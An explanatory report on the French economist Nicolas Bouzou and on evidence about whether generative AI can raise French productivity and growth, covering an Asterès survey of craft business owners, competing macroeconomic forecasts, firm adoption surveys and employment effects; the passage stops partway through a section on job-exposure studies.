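# Nicolas Bouzou on generative AI, productivity and French economic growth

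## Bouzou's argument that generative AI can raise French growth

Nicolas Bouzou is a French economist and essayist who favours free markets. He founded the consultancy Asterès in 2006. The firm publishes economic studies for public bodies and companies, according to *Nicolas Bouzou*, a profile by London Speaker Bureau, an agency that books him for talks. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, French economists have debated whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, can lift the country's weak growth. Asterès joined that debate with *L'IA et les chefs d'entreprise artisanale* (2024), a study of the time craft business owners save with AI.

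Bouzou is best known as a commentator. Kyiv Post's *Nicolas Bouzou*, an author profile, lists him as an editorialist for the weekly L'Express, the radio station Europe 1 and the news channel LCI, and as a lecturer at the University of Paris II Assas. An undated profile from a Montreal think tank, IEDM's *Nicolas Bouzou*, instead lists him as appearing on Radio Classique and weekly on the news channel BFM TV. He presides over the Rencontres de l'Avenir, an annual public debate in Saint-Raphaël that began in 2018. He has written some twenty books, including *La comédie (in)humaine* with Julia de Funès.

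### The missing texts

His statements on generative AI and growth are much harder to trace. Searches of L'Express and the business daily Les Échos found no column by him on the subject since late 2022. The searches did not cover his broadcasts on Europe 1 or Radio Classique, where he may have discussed it. XO published his book *La civilisation de la peur* ("The civilisation of fear") in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but no account of what it says about AI turned up, and the title doesn't indicate whether it covers the subject.

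The searches also found no growth forecast from him. Without dated texts, we cannot reliably say how fast he expects gains to arrive, which earlier technology he compares AI with, what he thinks of European regulation, or whether he had changed his mind by 2026.

Bouzou founded Asterès, but the firm's study should not be taken as his own forecast for France. It covers one group of business owners, and FAFCEA, a training fund for those owners, commissioned it.

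### Why the case for AI runs through productivity

Other economists have set out the general case for expecting growth from AI, and it starts from labour productivity. OFCE (2024), an economic research centre at Sciences Po in Paris, calculates this as GDP divided by the number of hours worked, after adjusting for inflation and for price differences between countries. Some economists use a looser measure. Bunel (2025), in *La productivité*, a talk by a Banque de France economist, notes that people often take GDP per inhabitant instead. The two can move apart: a country that puts more of its population to work raises GDP per inhabitant even if nobody produces more in an hour. A simple identity connects them:

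GDP per inhabitant = GDP per hour × hours per worker × share of inhabitants in work

GDP per hour then depends on two further things. One is how much capital (machines, buildings, software) workers have at their disposal. The other is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that neither extra labour nor extra capital explains, which economists usually take to reflect better technology and better organisation. In his lectures at the Collège de France, the economist Aghion (2024) accordingly lists four sources of growth: capital intensity, working time, the employment rate and total factor productivity. In the standard textbook version,

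growth of GDP per hour = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour

where α is capital's share of national income, roughly a third.

The formula helps explain why productivity limits growth in the long run. People can only work so many hours, and the employment rate cannot pass 100%. Adding capital works for longer, but with diminishing returns. If α is a third, 10% more capital per hour yields only about 3% more output per hour. Total factor productivity has no such ceiling. That is why the American economist Paul Krugman wrote, in a line quoted in a Banque de France (2025) teaching text, that productivity isn't everything, but in the long run it is almost everything. Small differences in productivity growth also compound. After thirty years, an economy whose hourly output grows by 1% a year produces about 35% more per hour, compared with 16% more at 0.5% a year.

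Generative AI could raise output per hour through either total factor productivity or capital. An accountant who drafts a letter in twenty minutes instead of thirty produces more per hour if she spends the ten minutes saved on other useful work. If the tool costs little, most of that gain will appear as total factor productivity. A company that buys servers to run AI also adds to capital.

Saving time raises the level of output only once. Suppose AI eventually makes French workers 5% more productive, and the change takes ten years to spread. Growth would be about half a percentage point a year higher during that decade, then return to its old rate, with output permanently higher. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep improving in ways that firms can use, or speed up the discovery of new products and methods.

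### France's slowdown and the American lead

Such a gain would be especially welcome in France. Productivity growth has slowed in many rich countries, but Cette and Chaney (2025) point out that labour productivity in France has fallen.

Temporary policies, rather than technology, account for some of the productivity France has lost since 2019. Support for apprenticeships, for example, brought many trainees onto company payrolls, and state-guaranteed loans helped firms through the pandemic. As those policies end, France should recover some of the loss. This makes AI's effect harder to judge, because a rebound in French productivity in the mid-2020s would coincide with the spread of ChatGPT but might owe little to it.

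The gap with the United States is older. DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, calculates that hourly productivity grew an average of 0.6 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in France between 1997 and 2019. Over 22 years that compounds to a relative gain of about 14%. DG Trésor attributes 0.8 points a year of American advantage to industries that produce digital technology or use it intensively. In the rest of the economy, productivity grew slightly faster in France, reducing the overall gap to 0.6 points. The intensive users include retail and financial services, and make up about a third of GDP in both countries.

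OFCE's researchers find that productivity rose more in sectors that rely heavily on information technology than in sectors that do not. They also ask whether weaker performance by the technology-heavy sectors in France has helped to widen the gap with the United States. DG Trésor's breakdown suggests that it has.

Aghion (2024) attributes the lasting gap in GDP per inhabitant between Europe as a whole and the United States mainly to Europe's lower total factor productivity. He also compares working time, employment and capital, but finds that they do not explain why the gap persists.

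These figures give some reason for optimism about AI, because France lags in the digital sectors, where AI seems most likely to help, and so has a lot of room to catch up. They also give reason for doubt. For a quarter of a century, French companies could buy much the same computers and software as their American competitors, but they got less out of them. Access to new technology was evidently not enough for them to keep up, and it is hard to see why access to a chatbot would be.

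### What France would have to do first

Cette and Chaney take seriously the hope that AI might restore enough growth to pay for needs such as the energy transition. They also warn that France and Europe risk falling behind economically, and want the state to help companies use and produce AI. DG Trésor likewise calls AI a growth opportunity for producers and heavy users of digital technology, and refers to public policies meant to make up for French firms' late start.

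Using AI and producing it affect growth differently, and so far the American lead is clearest in production. INSEE, the French statistics office, reports in *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) that since late 2022 the demand for AI has appeared in the United States mainly as faster business investment in hardware, software and data centres. That investment now contributes more to growth there than in France.

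This is not yet evidence of higher productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never save anyone any work. France could miss most of the construction boom and still gain later if its shops, banks and offices learned to work better with tools made elsewhere. It would have to pay foreign suppliers for those tools, which is one reason to want some production at home. But most French workers are in businesses that will use AI but never produce it, and any large gain in national productivity would have to come from those businesses.

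## The Asterès survey of craft business owners

Elie Kruk and Charles-Antoine Schwerer, two economists at Asterès, wrote the firm's 2024 study of AI and craft businesses. Bouzou was not a co-author. FAFCEA commissioned the study and was a partner in the survey behind it. The study covers the owners of France's 1.9 million craft businesses, who include bakers, builders, hairdressers and furniture makers. About two-thirds of these businesses have no employees. Nearly all the owners will use AI rather than produce it.

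Kruk and Schwerer asked owners how they spend their week and how much time AI saves them, then applied the answers to the whole sector. This combines two ways of estimating AI's effect. Forecasters often take a list of tasks, judge which ones AI could speed up, and scale the result up to a whole economy. Experimenters give the tool to one group of workers and measure what happens. Kruk and Schwerer expected AI to help more with running the business than with the craft itself, so they asked about eight management tasks, such as preparing quotes, chasing unpaid invoices and answering customers. Owners could also name other uses.

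### Who answered

The survey ran online in September 2024 among owners in FAFCEA's database. More than 1,700 replied, and about 1,200 replies were usable. Of these owners, 27% used AI at work, and 15% used it at least once a week. Another 12% did not know what it was.

Usage varied a good deal by trade. Only 16% of owners in building used AI, compared with 25% in food and 30% in manufacturing and services. Builders made up 21% of the sample but run 48% of French craft businesses. Kruk and Schwerer acknowledge that this pushes the overall figure up. Weighting each sector by its true size brings the rate down to 23%:

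0.48 × 16% + 0.45 × 30% + 0.06 × 25% ≈ 23%

They corrected only the usage rate, so the hours and savings still come from the lopsided sample. This probably matters less, because builders who use AI save a smaller share of their management time (16%, against 23% in the other trades) but spend more time on management (13 hours a week, against 10 or 11).

The sample also has far too many women, who are 67% of respondents but only 21% of French craftspeople. Kruk and Schwerer think this doesn't matter, because an earlier Asterès survey of 10,000 workers found no clear difference between men's and women's use of AI. But their own table suggests that roughly 30% of women and 20% of men use AI, since women are 75% of the AI users in it and 63% of the non-users. The trades that women work in may explain the difference, in which case the correction by sector already deals with much of it. If not,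 the true usage rate is below 23%.

The sample looks much like the sector as a whole in age and company size. The bigger concern is that owners chose whether to answer a survey about AI, and those already interested in it had more reason to reply. Kruk and Schwerer give a margin of error of 4% at a 99% confidence level, which is about right for a random sample of 1,200 but doesn't account for this self-selection.

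### Two hours a week

Among users, 84% said AI saved them time and 86% said it improved the quality of their work. On average, they reported that a task took about a third less time with AI. Asterès estimates that they save a total of 2.1 hours a week, or 5% of their working time.

Kruk and Schwerer acknowledge that owners reported these savings themselves and that nobody measured them. An owner had to guess, for example, how long a brochure would have taken to write without AI. Still, a saving of a third is plausible. In the experiments that Kruk and Schwerer cite, AI made customer support staff 14% more productive, while consultants worked 25% faster, people doing writing tasks gained 40% and programmers 56%. Those experiments had comparison groups, though, which the survey lacks.

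The 2.1-hour figure is harder to check. Multiplying the average time spent on each task by the saving and by the share of users who use AI for that task, then adding up the results, should give a similar figure. It gives only about 1.1 hours, even with miscellaneous uses included. The gap may arise because AI users do more management than other owners (12 hours a week against 9.5), and those who use AI for publicity may spend far longer on publicity than average. But the study doesn't give AI users' hours for each task, so readers cannot check whether this explains the gap.

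If 23% of craft business owners used AI in autumn 2024 and saved an average of 2.1 hours a week, the average saving across all owners was about half an hour a week, or roughly 1% of a 46-hour week. This is the part of the study closest to an observed result, since the larger figures all depend on what other owners might do later.

### Three scenarios

Kruk and Schwerer project the savings in three scenarios. In each, every owner in France uses AI, but how much they use it for varies.

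In the conservative scenario, owners who do not yet use AI start using it as much as the average user does now, and current users do not increase their use. The saving is 1.7 hours a week, lower than the 2.1 hours that current users report, because the new users have less management work to speed up. Kruk and Schwerer point out that the early users had the most to gain.

The intermediate scenario assumes that every owner uses AI for all eight management tasks and saves the same percentage of time as people who already do. The weekly saving rises to 3.2 hours. The table breaks this down by task, and its last column multiplies the hours spent on each task by the percentage saved.

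| Task | Hours a week, all owners | Saving reported by users | Share of AI users who use it for this | Hours saved if everyone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relations | 2.0 | 32% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Supplies and stock | 1.6 | 32% | 4% | 0.51 |
| Publicity material | 1.5 | 32% | 81% | 0.48 |
| Quotes | 1.4 | 16% | 4% | 0.22 |
| Invoicing and reminders | 1.2 | 27% | 2% | 0.32 |
| Cash management | 1.2 | 46% | 4% | 0.55 |
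| Scheduling | 0.9 | 43% | 2% | 0.39 |
| Legal paperwork | 0.2 | 34% | 4% | 0.07 |

Publicity and customer relations are the only tasks for which many owners used AI, and together they account for 1.1 of the 3.2 hours. The other two-thirds comes from six tasks for which hardly anyone used it. Only 246 people answered the question about savings by task, so 4% is about ten owners and 2% is about five. The 46% saving on cash management, which the scenario extends to 1.9 million businesses, comes from around ten people who chose to use AI for that task, presumably because it suited them. Kruk and Schwerer set a very low threshold by treating a use as open to everybody once at least 2% of the sample has adopted it.

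The optimistic scenario adds the uses that owners named themselves, mostly retouching photographs and looking for ideas. Owners who used AI in these ways saved 35% of the 3.2 hours a week they spent on such work. Extending that saving to everyone adds 1.1 hours, for a total of 4.3 hours saved per week. Kruk and Schwerer concede that these uses were quite varied, and it is hard to believe that every owner, including every plumber, spends three hours a week on photo retouching and brainstorming.

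### The national totals

Asterès converts the weekly savings into national figures. The last column recalculates the hours.

| Scenario | Hours saved per owner per week | Productivity gain | Extra output a year | Full-time equivalents | Hours a year, as printed | Hours a year, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.7 | 4% | €2.5 billion | 78,000 | 142 million | 142 million |
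| Intermediate | 3.2 | 7% | €4.8 billion | 145,000 | 248 million | 268 million |
| Optimistic | 4.3 | 9% | €6.5 billion | 197,000 | 319 million | 359 million |

The productivity gain is the hours saved as a share of a 46-hour week. This slightly understates the rise in output per hour. For example, an owner who finishes the same work in 41.7 hours instead of 46 produces about 10% more per hour.

The annual hours saved should equal the weekly saving multiplied by 1.9 million owners and by the number of weeks they work. In the conservative scenario, the printed total of 142 million hours implies about 44 weeks. At 44 weeks, the other two totals come to 268 and 359 million hours, well above the study's figures. Those printed totals are probably mistakes, because the study's job equivalents match the recalculated hours. Every scenario then has roughly 1,820 to 1,850 hours per job, close to a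 35-hour week all year round. The euro figures also match the recalculated hours, at about €18 an hour.

The 78,000 full-time equivalents measure the total time saved if each of 1.9 million owners saves 1.7 hours a week. These savings could not eliminate 78,000 jobs, because they are spread across so many owners, most of whom have no staff to let go.

The extra output would equal between 0.09% and 0.22% of French GDP, which was about €2.9 trillion in 2024. Even in the optimistic scenario, the one-off gain spread over ten years would add only about 0.02 percentage points a year to French growth. Craft business owners are only about one in sixteen French workers, so a small national total is expected and is weak evidence about what AI might do for office workers. Part of the gain had already happened by the time of the survey, since the totals include owners who were using AI in 2024.

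### Would every owner use it, and would they work the hours saved?

Kruk and Schwerer set no date for universal adoption of AI. Small businesses have been taking it up quickly. According to a white paper on artisanat.fr (2025), the website of France's chambers of trades and crafts, 29% of firms with one to nine employees use AI, up from 14% a year earlier. But the white paper cites a 2024 survey in which more than a third of firms were indifferent to AI, were jaded about it or saw it as a threat. In another survey that year, only 43% of the heads of very small businesses considered AI suitable for a company of their size.

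Building, which makes up nearly half the sector, may be the slowest to change. Observatoire des métiers du BTP's *Étude sur la perception et l’intégration des outils d’intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes construction firms' use of AI as still limited, and finds that bosses of larger companies know the technology better. Across the economy, larger firms are more likely to use AI. Insee's *Le taux d’usage de l’intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois* finds AI in 18% of firms in 2025, but in 58% of those with 250 or more employees. In Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026), more than two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees report using generative AI.

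Even if everyone adopts AI, the billions of euros in extra output depend on owners working the hours they save. Kruk and Schwerer acknowledge that an owner can produce more, work less, or do some of both. The output figures assume that all the time saved goes into production, while the figures for hours and job equivalents express the same gain as free time. An owner who already works 46 hours a week may well prefer to go home earlier. That owner would benefit and output per hour would rise, but hours worked would fall and GDP would stay the same.

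Extra working hours also increase sales only if there is enough demand. A roofer with a waiting list can spend two saved hours roofing, but a baker who already bakes enough for the neighbourhood can't sell more bread just because updating the website took less time. And since publicity is by far the most common use of generative AI, some of the customers one business gains may come from another.

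The estimates could also be too low. Kruk and Schwerer assume the technology of autumn 2024, when the first tools were about two years old, and they expect how owners reorganise their work to change quickly. They do not count time saved by employees or put a value on better quality, although most users reported better quality. They value the extra output at the average pay of craftspeople in general, which they consider cautious for business owners.

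### Who pays for Asterès's studies

FAFCEA is a training fund, so it has some interest in a finding that owners would gain from learning to use AI. Kruk and Schwerer state that they worked completely independently.

Asterès' business depends on commissions like this one. On its home page, *Cabinet d'études économiques*, it offers to assess the impact of an innovation or policy and to produce data on a sector where none exists. According to its catalogue, *Les études*, clients sign an ethics charter that guarantees the firm's independence.

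In the charter printed at the back of the FAFCEA study, Asterès states that companies and trade federations regularly approach it ahead of their lobbying, especially around budget debates, and that it may accept money for work showing that a measure would harm them. Clients must accept that Asterès does not promise results before doing the analysis and that it follows a standard method, with public statistics or data it has designed itself. A client who changes the conclusions without the consultants' full approval becomes the study's only signatory and loses the right to use the Asterès name. In public debate, the consultants defend only work they did themselves.

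These are sensible protections against a client rewriting the findings, but they do less about the choice of question, which normally comes from the client. Nothing in the charter prevents a client from shelving a study it dislikes. The assumptions in the FAFCEA study are at least visible, and readers can see from the published tables how much of the 3.2 hours comes from a few respondents.

The survey of 10,000 workers would be a better basis for judging AI's effect on French employees, but Kruk and Schwerer mention it only in passing and leave it out of their bibliography. The catalogue lists studies of open-source software and digital competition but none on generative AI. It also omits the FAFCEA study, so it is incomplete. A later Asterès report on technology, *La dependance aux cloud et logiciels americains* (2025), is instead about how much European firms spend on American cloud services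 and software. Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that use digital technology, commissioned it. The report estimates this spending at €264 billion a year, relying on interviews because good data were scarce.

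## Other economists' growth estimates and what French firms report

Economists have two main ways of forecasting how much AI will add to economy-wide growth. They can look at the effects of earlier technologies or add up the savings on individual tasks, much as Asterès did for craft businesses. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used both methods in *AI and Growth*.

### Comparing AI with electricity and computers

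Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, assuming it produces an acceleration similar to those that came with electricity and computers. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1913 to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, when factories were switching to electric motors. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% a year between 1984 and 1995 to 2.2% between 1995 and 2007, as computers and the internet spread. Aghion and Bunel put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5% a year, so even their lower estimate would more than double it. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, just as growth fell back after both earlier waves.

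The comparison with electricity is weakest on timing. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories ran all their machines from one central shaft and owners first had to redesign the building around separate motors. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and so expect gains from AI within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put those gains in the 2050s. The delay may well be shorter, since an office can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything, but the history of electricity doesn't show which starting date is right for AI.

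The choice of country matters as much. The lower figure of 0.8 points describes the effect of computers in the United States. Cette and Chaney (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, describe the gains from digital technology as weak, if not negligible, in the great majority of advanced countries, although those countries used it heavily. DG Trésor's comparison of France and the United States is consistent with this. Applying the American figure to France therefore assumes that French firms will achieve gains with AI that they did not achieve with computers.

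### Adding up the savings on tasks

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out the other approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics: when an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains by roughly the saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. If an activity makes up 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, the economy gains about 0.5%. For AI, the calculation has four terms:

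gain in total factor productivity over ten years = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu takes 19.9% for the first term, from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. For the second he uses 23%, from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) that compared the cost of such systems with the wages they would save. His 27% saving is the average of two experiments that Asterès also cites, on customer support (14%) and writing (40%). Labour accounts for 57% of costs in the exposed tasks. The result is

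0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 points a year. A later version of his paper gives a maximum of 0.66%. Acemoglu also has a lower estimate, of about 0.55% over the decade, which allows for the many tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments.

Asterès mistakenly cites Acemoglu's estimate as 0.55% a year, when that is the total over ten years and the annual rate is about 0.055 points. Cette and Chaney report it correctly, as roughly half a point over ten years. The error makes Acemoglu look almost as optimistic as Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points Asterès quotes in the same sentence. Their figures are at least fourteen times his. The error doesn't affect the survey results, because Asterès doesn't use Acemoglu's number in its own calculations.

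### Why the same formula gives such different answers

Aghion and Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula and get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They call 0.68 their median estimate, although it comes from one chosen set of inputs rather than the middle of a distribution. Each figure in the last column of the table is Acemoglu's 0.07 recalculated with only that row's input changed to Aghion and Bunel's central value.

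| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Aghion and Bunel, range | Points a year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% | 0.21 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% | 0.15 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% | 0.10 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0.07 |

Exposure makes the biggest difference. With Acemoglu's 19.9% and all their other inputs unchanged, Aghion and Bunel would get 0.23 points a year instead of 0.68. Their 60% exposure figure comes from research on the abilities people need for their work rather than the tasks they do. This test is looser because a job can call for abilities that AI has even if AI can't speed up most of the work. The 60% figure also fits poorly with a 40% saving, which comes from programming, writing and customer support, where AI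 was likely to do well. Savings would presumably be smaller in a group of tasks three times as large.

Aghion and Bunel have the better case on the share of tasks where AI is profitable. Acemoglu's 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they had been, the share rises to about 50% within ten years. The cost of a computer vision system, which a firm may have to build and install, is also a poor guide to the cost of a chatbot subscription.

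Their higher saving comes from two decisions. They count the programming experiment (56%), which Acemoglu leaves out because the task was narrowly defined. They also use 25% for customer support instead of 14%, since the gain grew during the first months.

Neither version of the calculation includes AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel argue that AI could raise growth permanently if it helps scientists find new ideas, but they do not estimate by how much. They also warn that a few large companies dominate the supply of data and computing power and could keep out innovative newcomers. They see such weak competition as one reason the computer boom of the 1990s faded.

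### Better models and later estimates

All these forecasts rest on experiments with early models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a study of translators, estimates that the model behind the 14% gain took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and the one behind the 40% gain about 10²⁴. The translators used models trained with around 10²⁵ operations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the savings in Acemoglu's formula are probably too low for the tools firms can buy today.

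The effect on growth is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up with consultants, data analysts and managers, extends the trend in model quality ten years ahead and estimates a 20% rise in national productivity, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure. But the calculation leaves out the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable, in effect assuming that firms will use AI for all of them. It also treats a projected productivity gain of 175% as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs about 64% less time per task. With that saving, the rise in national productivity over ten years is 1.7% using Acemoglu's 23% for the share of profitable tasks, or 3.6% using Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

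So better models could multiply Acemoglu's estimate by two to five even if they affected the same range of tasks. They would presumably widen that range too, which would raise the estimate further. Acemoglu remained unconvinced in June 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that AI was still not great at hard tasks and that truly huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human mental work).

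The most useful recent estimates for France come from economists at the OECD. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapt Acemoglu's method to each country's mix of industries. They assume a 30% gain on exposed tasks, and they project how many firms will use AI in their core business instead of asking whether it is profitable. Adoption follows the path of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one.

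Filippucci and colleagues expect between 15% and 50% of firms in France, Italy and Japan to use AI in this way by 2034, against 30% to about 60% in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Across the G7, they estimate that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1 point in the medium one and 0.8 to 1.3 points in the fast one. Since these estimates depend heavily on adoption, France probably belongs in the lower half of each range.

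Comparing these figures with the earlier ones requires a conversion, because some forecasts are for labour productivity and others for total factor productivity. When total factor productivity rises, new equipment becomes more worthwhile, so firms buy more of it, which raises labour productivity further. If capital grows as fast as output and capital's share of income is a third, labour productivity rises about 1.5 times as much as total factor productivity.

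| Forecast | As published | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% total factor productivity over ten years | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | 0.68 points of total factor productivity a year (range 0.07–1.24) | 1.0 (0.1–1.9) |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | 0.8–1.3 points of labour productivity a year | 0.8–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity a year | 0.4–1.3 |
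| Filippucci and colleagues, Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 points of labour productivity a year | 0.2–0.8 |

Aghion and Bunel's two methods give fairly similar estimates once converted. BNP Paribas's literature review reports a lower global scenario, in which total factor productivity rises by 2.4% in ten years and GDP by 4%, or about 0.4 points a year. For France, an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add about €30 billion to annual output after ten years, and a full point would add about €300 billion.

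Cette and Chaney decline to choose a number. They conclude that AI will probably raise productivity, but that the size and duration of the effect are highly uncertain. They accept that AI may need time, as electricity did. They also take seriously the American economist Robert Gordon's view that the rapid growth of the twentieth century was exceptional and that slow growth is normal. If a rebound comes, they expect it sooner in the United States, which has a more flexible economy and produces most of the AI. Their caution seems right because the forecasts depend so much on a few uncertain inputs, though it applies to Acemoglu's low figure as much as to the high ones.

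### What French firms have noticed so far

By 2026 there was some direct evidence from French companies. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, which ran from late February to early April. The survey covered manufacturing, construction and many services, which together make up about half of the French economy. It did not cover shops, wholesalers or finance.

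Of the firms surveyed, 67% used generative AI, mostly in a limited way or as an experiment. Of those users, 31% said AI had raised their productivity over the previous three years, and only 6% described the gain as significant. Among all firms, 22% reported a gain. That is well above the 9% in a similar survey of American, British, German and Australian firms in November 2025, although the French survey was done a few months later.

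The firms did not say how large their gains were, so the survey can't confirm or refute any of the forecasts. If each of the 22% had become 3% more productive, the average firm would have gained about 0.7% in three years, or 0.2 points a year. That would exceed Acemoglu's estimate for the sectors in the survey, but the 3% is only an assumption. The question defined productivity as sales per employee, which goes up when a firm raises its prices. Among users of generative AI, 4% said AI had led them to raise prices and 1% said it had led them to cut prices, so price increases can explain only a small part of the reported gains. A bigger problem is that managers had to judge for themselves how much of any change was due to AI.

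Gains were more common where firms used AI heavily. In information and communication, 91% of firms used generative AI and a third used it intensively. In professional, scientific and technical services, more than 40% of firms reported higher productivity. Elsewhere, AI mostly helps with office work. Among firms with AI, 74% use it mainly for support functions such as marketing and administration, and 14% mainly in production. Genre and Parpais suspect that gains depend on how deeply firms build AI into their work, but they say this needs more research. Firms that had more to gain may also have been the first to use AI intensively.

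The answers also bear on the inputs to the task-based formula. Among firms that did not use AI, only 9% cited cost as an obstacle, which is another reason to think Acemoglu's 23% is too low for generative AI. But 49% said they had found no use for it. Some may not have looked thoroughly, but their answer is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could help with 60% of the economy's work.

Firms expect more from the next three years. Of those using AI or planning to, 60% expect it to raise productivity, and 17% expect a significant rise. Genre and Parpais warn that national statistics may be slow to show this. Firms may first spend their savings on software, training and reorganisation, and some of the benefit may come as better services, which statisticians find hard to measure.

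Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who also co-founded an AI consulting firm, puts US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, according to The Decoder, almost double the average of the past decade. He believes that AI is starting to raise productivity after an initial period in which firms bore the costs of reorganising. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* disputes this, on the grounds that big gains normally come when firms reorganise production around a technology, not just when workers use it more often. Productivity growth varies a good deal from year to year, so one strong year is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

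### Why Insee finds fewer users

Insee found that 18% of firms used AI in 2025, far below the Banque de France's 67%. The main reason is probably that Insee asks only about organised use, while the Banque de France counts limited and experimental use. If an employee sometimes asks ChatGPT to draft an email, the firm should answer no to Insee. Insee also ran its survey a year earlier, in the first quarter of 2025, when adoption was rising fast, having gone from 6% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Its survey also includes firms with 10 to 19 employees, as well as shops and wholesalers, where only 13% use AI.

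Organised use of generative AI was rarer still. Insee's 18% includes older technologies such as image recognition, and only 43% of the firms with AI, or about 8% of all firms, used it to generate text or speech. But large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones, so the firms that use it employ 59% of the workers in the sectors that Insee covers.

Insee's measure is more useful for forecasting growth because it is closer to what Filippucci and colleagues project, which is use in core business functions. Insee's figure already exceeds 15%, the bottom of their range for 2034. Either their slow scenario is too pessimistic for France, or much of the organised use that Insee counts is still too limited to meet their definition.

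### Investment in France and the United States

INSEE calculates that investment in computer hardware, software and data centres added 0.7 points to American growth in 2025, a third of the total. The French figure was about 0.1 points.

Not all of that American investment is due to AI. Hardware and software alone contributed 0.6 points in 2025, but they had already contributed an average of 0.4 points a year between 1990 and 2022. The comparison between the two countries is also approximate, because the French figure covers business investment in information and communication services and France has no statistics on data centre construction like those in the United States.

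INSEE also sees one possible sign of higher productivity in France. In computer and information services, output has kept growing since 2023 while employment has fallen. But this industry employs only 3% of private-sector workers, and INSEE cautions that the change can't be attributed to generative AI alone.

### Where Bouzou's view would fit

Bouzou is not in the table of forecasts because no growth figure from him has been found. Every forecast here, including Acemoglu's, supports the argument that AI can raise French growth, but a large effect depends on more demanding conditions. In Filippucci and colleagues' projections, France gains 0.8 points a year or more only if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, with up to half of firms using it in their core business by 2034. In early 2026, most French firms that used generative AI were still using it to write office text.

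## Which jobs change: Bouzou's claims and the employment evidence

When workers produce more per hour, their employers can sell more or employ fewer people, so a forecast of higher growth isn't enough to predict what happens to jobs. People who say AI will change work may mean three things. They may mean that tasks change within a job, as when an accountant spends less time entering figures and more time advising clients. They may mean that some occupations shrink, so that firms employ fewer accountants. Or they may mean that total employment falls, because the accountants who lose their jobs find no other work.

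Bouzou published *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is humanity's future") in 2017. The title suggests that he did not expect machines to end work, but the book predates ChatGPT by five years. No dated statement from him on generative AI and jobs has turned up, so it is unclear which of the three claims he accepts, which occupations he expects to shrink or grow, and what training he would recommend.

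### How the same tool can cut jobs and create them

*L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), a note for DG Trésor, describes two opposing effects. AI displaces workers when it takes over their tasks. It can also create work, because higher productivity lowers costs and improves products, so customers buy more.

Suppose 100 software developers complete 1,000 projects a year, and AI raises their productivity by 25%, close to the 26% found in field experiments with developers. The same work now takes 80 developers, so 20 jobs go if customers want no more software than before. But each project also takes 20% less labour. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls by 20% too. If the lower price raises demand to 1,250 projects, all 100 developers keep their jobs, and at 1,400 projects firms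 need 112 developers.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. In this example, employment holds steady at an elasticity of 1. Chopard and colleagues reproduce OpenAI estimates that put the elasticity above 1 for the work of graphic designers and software developers, and close to 0 for that of firefighters and senior executives. But an elasticity above 1 is not always enough to maintain employment. If labour makes up only half the cost of a project, the price falls by 10% instead of 20%, and keeping all 100 developers requires an elasticity of about 2.

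Jobs can also appear in other industries. Customers who pay less for software have money left over, and the businesses where they spend it may hire. This effect is weak when the tool is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, because the job is lost but prices hardly fall. Some of the gain may come as shorter working hours, possibly including those of craft business owners.

### Why estimates of exposed jobs range from 5% to 60%

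Exposure studies are mainly relevant to the claim that tasks will change. Chopard and colleagues report that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5% to 60%. They draw on Unédic's *Emploi et IA générative* (2025), a review of economic research by the body that manages French unemployment insurance.

Researchers usually score an occupation task by task. The scores may come from experts, patents or an AI model, so two studies can rate the same occupation differently.

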